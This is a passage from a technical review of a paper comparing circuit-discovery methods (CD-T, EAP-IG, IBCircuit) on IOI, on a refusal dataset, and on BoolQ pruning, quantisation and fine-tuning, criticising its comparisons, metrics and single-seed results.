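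The implementations could also differ in other ways. Seth and colleagues rewrote CD-T to work with several model families, and they list two approximations, one for rotary position embeddings and one for gated MLPs. GPT-2 has neither, so these approximations can't be the cause here, but leaving out the rounds or the adjustment for each layer could be. The list of manual heads matters too, because the six groups named in the appendix don't include the Negative Name Movers, which CD-T is supposed to be good at finding. Any of these heads in CD-T's top three would count as a mistake.

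Running the library's CD-T on heads alone with the ABC mean would test whether it reproduces the original result. Changing the mean and then adding the MLPs would show the effect of each change. Seth and colleagues report no such runs, so the recall of 0.00 is poor evidence that CD-T can't find the IOI heads.

This result is also poor evidence for their own interpretation that CD-T found a faithful circuit with no heads from the manual one. They measured faithfulness on the full circuit of 109 nodes, but recall on only its top 15. The full circuit has about 97 heads, plus the MLPs. Even if CD-T had ranked all but its top three heads at random, we would expect the full circuit to include ten of the 15 manual heads. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) warns about this kind of comparison and argues that any claim about overlap should specify the subgraph,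 the pruning threshold and the level of comparison.

Two faithful circuits can differ. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" for cases where two circuits both perform nearly as well as the full model but share few edges. The IOI experiment can't show anything similar for nodes, because any two circuits that each contain 109 of the 156 nodes must share at least 62.

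CD-T may have scored perfectly under zero ablation because its circuit kept every MLP and left out only 47 heads, many of which may do little on IOI. A comparison with circuits made of all the MLPs and 97 random heads would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

### One refusal dataset, two methods

Seth and colleagues also ran a paired and a clean-only method on a dataset that did not come from a template. It has 334 rows, each with a harmful request, a benign request and the answers to both. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has to answer "No" to the harmful request and "Yes" to the benign one. EAP-IG used the harmful request as the clean prompt and the benign request as the corrupted one. IBCircuit used the same file without the corrupted prompts.

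| | EAP-IG | IBCircuit |
|---|---|---|
| Rows used | 265 | 334 |
| Units kept | 256 of 364 nodes | 30,106 of 43,008 neurons |
| Main result | 85% of the gap recovered under patching | Probability of the correct answer 0.90, against 0.87 for the full model |
| Zero-ablation faithfulness | −2.61 | Not reported |
| Score relative to random circuits | 1.71 times | Not reported |
| Time | 4.5 minutes | 2.7 minutes |

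The library dropped 69 rows, a fifth of the data, because the two requests in each had different numbers of tokens. The remaining pairs may not be typical, since they contain only requests that match in length. IBCircuit doesn't need token alignment and could use every row.

Under patching, EAP-IG's circuit recovered 85 per cent of the difference between the model's scores on harmful and benign requests. The score is the logit for "No" minus the logit for "Yes". When the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, the score on harmful requests fell to −1.55, so "Yes" now had the higher logit. The circuit's faithfulness was −2.61, which means the score was below the benign baseline by 2.61 times the original difference.

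Seth and colleagues conclude that locating a safety behaviour is not the same as preserving it when the model changes. That is true, but their result doesn't establish that the circuit specifically turns refusal into compliance. Zeroing 108 nodes may have broken the model so that it answered "Yes" to everything. The isolated circuit's score on benign requests would help distinguish these two explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

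IBCircuit's seemingly better result measures something different. The harmful request was the clean prompt, so removing the corrupted prompts apparently left only harmful requests, all with the correct answer "No". A circuit that outputs "No" for every request would then do well.

Suppose a circuit favours "No" in general and contains nothing that distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones. It could pass IBCircuit's test by giving "No" a probability of 0.90 on every harmful request. Under patching, its components would have the same outputs on the harmful request as on the benign one, and the rest of the model would keep its outputs from the benign request. The model's final output would therefore match its output on the benign request, so recovery would be 0 per cent.

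This worry is realistic because the model itself may be biased towards "No". In the paired experiment, random circuits scored close to the full model on benign requests. The library calculates a ratio such as 1.71 only if the random circuits' score is positive, so the score on benign requests was probably positive as well.

The search has a similar problem if every clean prompt is a harmful request. IBCircuit could then drop a component that signals only harmfulness, just as it could drop one that signals only a repeated name in IOI. Adding the benign requests as unpaired clean prompts would make the signal vary across the prompts.

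The circuits also differ in their units. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers of 12 heads, and each head has 128 channels, which makes exactly 43,008 channels. The MLP outputs would add another 43,008. IBCircuit's mask therefore seems to have covered only the heads or only the MLPs, leaving the other half of the model intact. EAP-IG selected from heads and MLPs together.

For these reasons we can't compare 85 per cent with 0.90, or conclude that the clean-only method did better. A fair comparison would run the same tests on both circuits, on the same rows and with equal numbers of the same units. Seth and colleagues didn't measure how much the two circuits overlap or whether either is stable across seeds. They tested only the paired circuit for robustness. Its score did not change when they paraphrased the requests, but they acknowledge elsewhere that their automatic rewriting may leave prompts like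 these unchanged.

### Pruning with circuit scores

If an algorithm ranks components well, deleting the lowest-ranked ones should do little harm. Seth and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They removed the 30 per cent of heads and MLPs that each algorithm ranked lowest, and compared the results with those from a random ranking and three standard pruning criteria. Magnitude removes components with small weights, Wanda also uses activations, and Taylor uses gradients to estimate how much each removal would increase the model's loss.

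The table also gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary prose. Perplexity was 11 before pruning. The accuracy column shows the retained share multiplied by the original accuracy of 75.5 per cent.

| Ranking | Accuracy retained | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 102.7% | 77.5% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | 98.6% | 74.4% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | 92.7% | 70.0% | 56 |
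| EAP | 86.6% | 65.4% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 43.1% | 36 |
| Random | 51.9% | 39.2% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | 50.2% | 37.9% | 1,407 |
| Magnitude | 50.1% | 37.8% | 3,335 |
| Wanda | 50.1% | 37.8% | 13,000 |

IBCircuit did best of the five circuit methods and came close to Taylor, while EAP-IG and CD-T lost roughly half the accuracy. Whether a method needs pairs of clean and corrupted prompts doesn't predict how well it does, since the two methods that use only clean prompts came first and last.

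The BoolQ accuracies are less informative than they look because about 62 per cent of the answers in the evaluation set are "yes". A model that always answers "no" gets 37.8 per cent, which is the same as magnitude and Wanda and almost the same as CD-T. Always answering "yes" would give about 62 per cent, or 82 per cent of the original accuracy, and EAP's 65.4 per cent is only slightly better. EAP-IG's model predicts ordinary text better than any of the others, so its low accuracy may come partly from a shift towards "no". Testing on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions would show how much of the difference between EAP and EAP-IG is real. IBCircuit's 74.4 per cent is well above what either constant answer would get, but its perplexity of 156 means that the pruned model is much worse at predicting ordinary text.

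Seth and colleagues also compared patching recovery with retained accuracy across ten rankings, the nine in the table plus one more. The rank correlation was −0.78 (p = 0.010), so circuits that looked more faithful tended to be worse guides for pruning. IBCircuit was an exception and scored high on both measures. CD-T, Wanda and magnitude had high patching recovery, but pruning with them left the model useless.

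The 70 per cent of components selected by magnitude passed the patching test with high recovery, even though this method chooses components by the size of their weights and ignores the task. This supports the view that patching is too easy a test for circuits this large, although magnitude did badly on the same test in the refusal experiment.

The replacement value is another possible explanation. Pruning sets components to zero, so it can remove ones that help the model process any question, while patching leaves those almost unchanged. Zero-ablation faithfulness should therefore predict pruning results better, but the paper doesn't report that correlation, and CD-T did badly here despite a perfect zero-ablation score on IOI. However, that score came from a different model and task, and the library's CD-T relies on approximations for the rotary embeddings and gated MLPs that Llama uses.

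The correlation of −0.78 is also one selected result from a larger audit of ten rankings on two models and two tasks, *Faithfulness is not actionability*, which Seth and colleagues list as under review. They call this result the sharpest case and add that the correlation changes sign between tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the audit "replicates qualitatively" on a second model and task. These statements can both be true if the general finding is that faithfulness is a poor guide to pruning, but the change of sign rules out a general rule that more faithful circuits prune worse.

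*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), a related study from the same laboratory, reports more favourable results for attribution. It examines how well different rankings identify neurons that a model can do without. Rankings from layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients were two to four orders of magnitude more accurate than random rankings or those based on weight magnitude or activation size. However, the best attribution method for making a model refuse harmful requests differed between Llama and Qwen, so a ranking of methods from one model may not hold for another.

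### Quantisation and fine-tuning

Pruning is an unusually severe use of a circuit because it either keeps a component or removes it. Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, and a circuit can determine which components keep their full precision. Seth and colleagues stored most weights in 3 bits and compared nine rankings on two models. The accuracy retained correlated significantly with zero-ablation faithfulness (0.73, p = 0.031) but not with patching recovery (0.23, p = 0.55). They suggest that rounding weights resembles zero ablation more than it resembles swapping activations between prompts, which is plausible, but nine rankings are too few to establish it.

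In the last experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 500 BoolQ questions and let only 30 per cent of its components change. Accuracy was 69.7 per cent when they chose the components with IBCircuit and 66.7 per cent when they chose them at random, a difference of nine questions on a 300-question test. Across 16 combinations of model and ranking, circuit selection averaged 0.1 percentage points below random selection. Nur'aini and colleagues got a similar result when they trained the heads of their sentiment circuit.

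Limiting training to part of the model protected its general ability, whichever part was trained. Perplexity rose from 11 to between 11.7 and 14.1 with either kind of mask, and to between 14.2 and 22.0 when the whole model could change. How much the model learned about BoolQ is harder to judge, because it scored 41.3 per cent before training in this experiment but 75.5 per cent at the start of the pruning experiment, which used a different evaluation protocol. Much of the apparent gain may have come from learning the answer format or learning to answer "yes" more often.

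### Single seeds and the library's makers

All results come from a single run except the overlap measurements in the six-model comparison, which used more than one seed. Wu and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits change with a new batch of prompts, and IBCircuit's random noise is another source of variation. A second seed is unlikely to reverse the largest gaps, such as nine manual heads for EAP-IG against none for CD-T. It could well change the order of EAP and EAP-IG under zero ablation, or the order of the top few pruning methods.

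Averages over prompts can also hide failures, even with several seeds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews earlier work in which circuits with good average scores failed on individual inputs, and notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. The CircuitKIT experiments report only averages and don't include a knockout test.

Seth and colleagues both built the library and tested it. They didn't invent IBCircuit or CD-T, so they have no obvious reason to favour either paired or clean-only methods. But where their results differ from the original papers, their own code may be the cause, and they don't report reproducing the original experiments first. They also have an interest in finding that different tests disagree, because running several tests together is one of the library's main selling points. However, they did publish results that reflect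 badly on the library. EAP-IG, its recommended default, was among the worst of their pruning methods.
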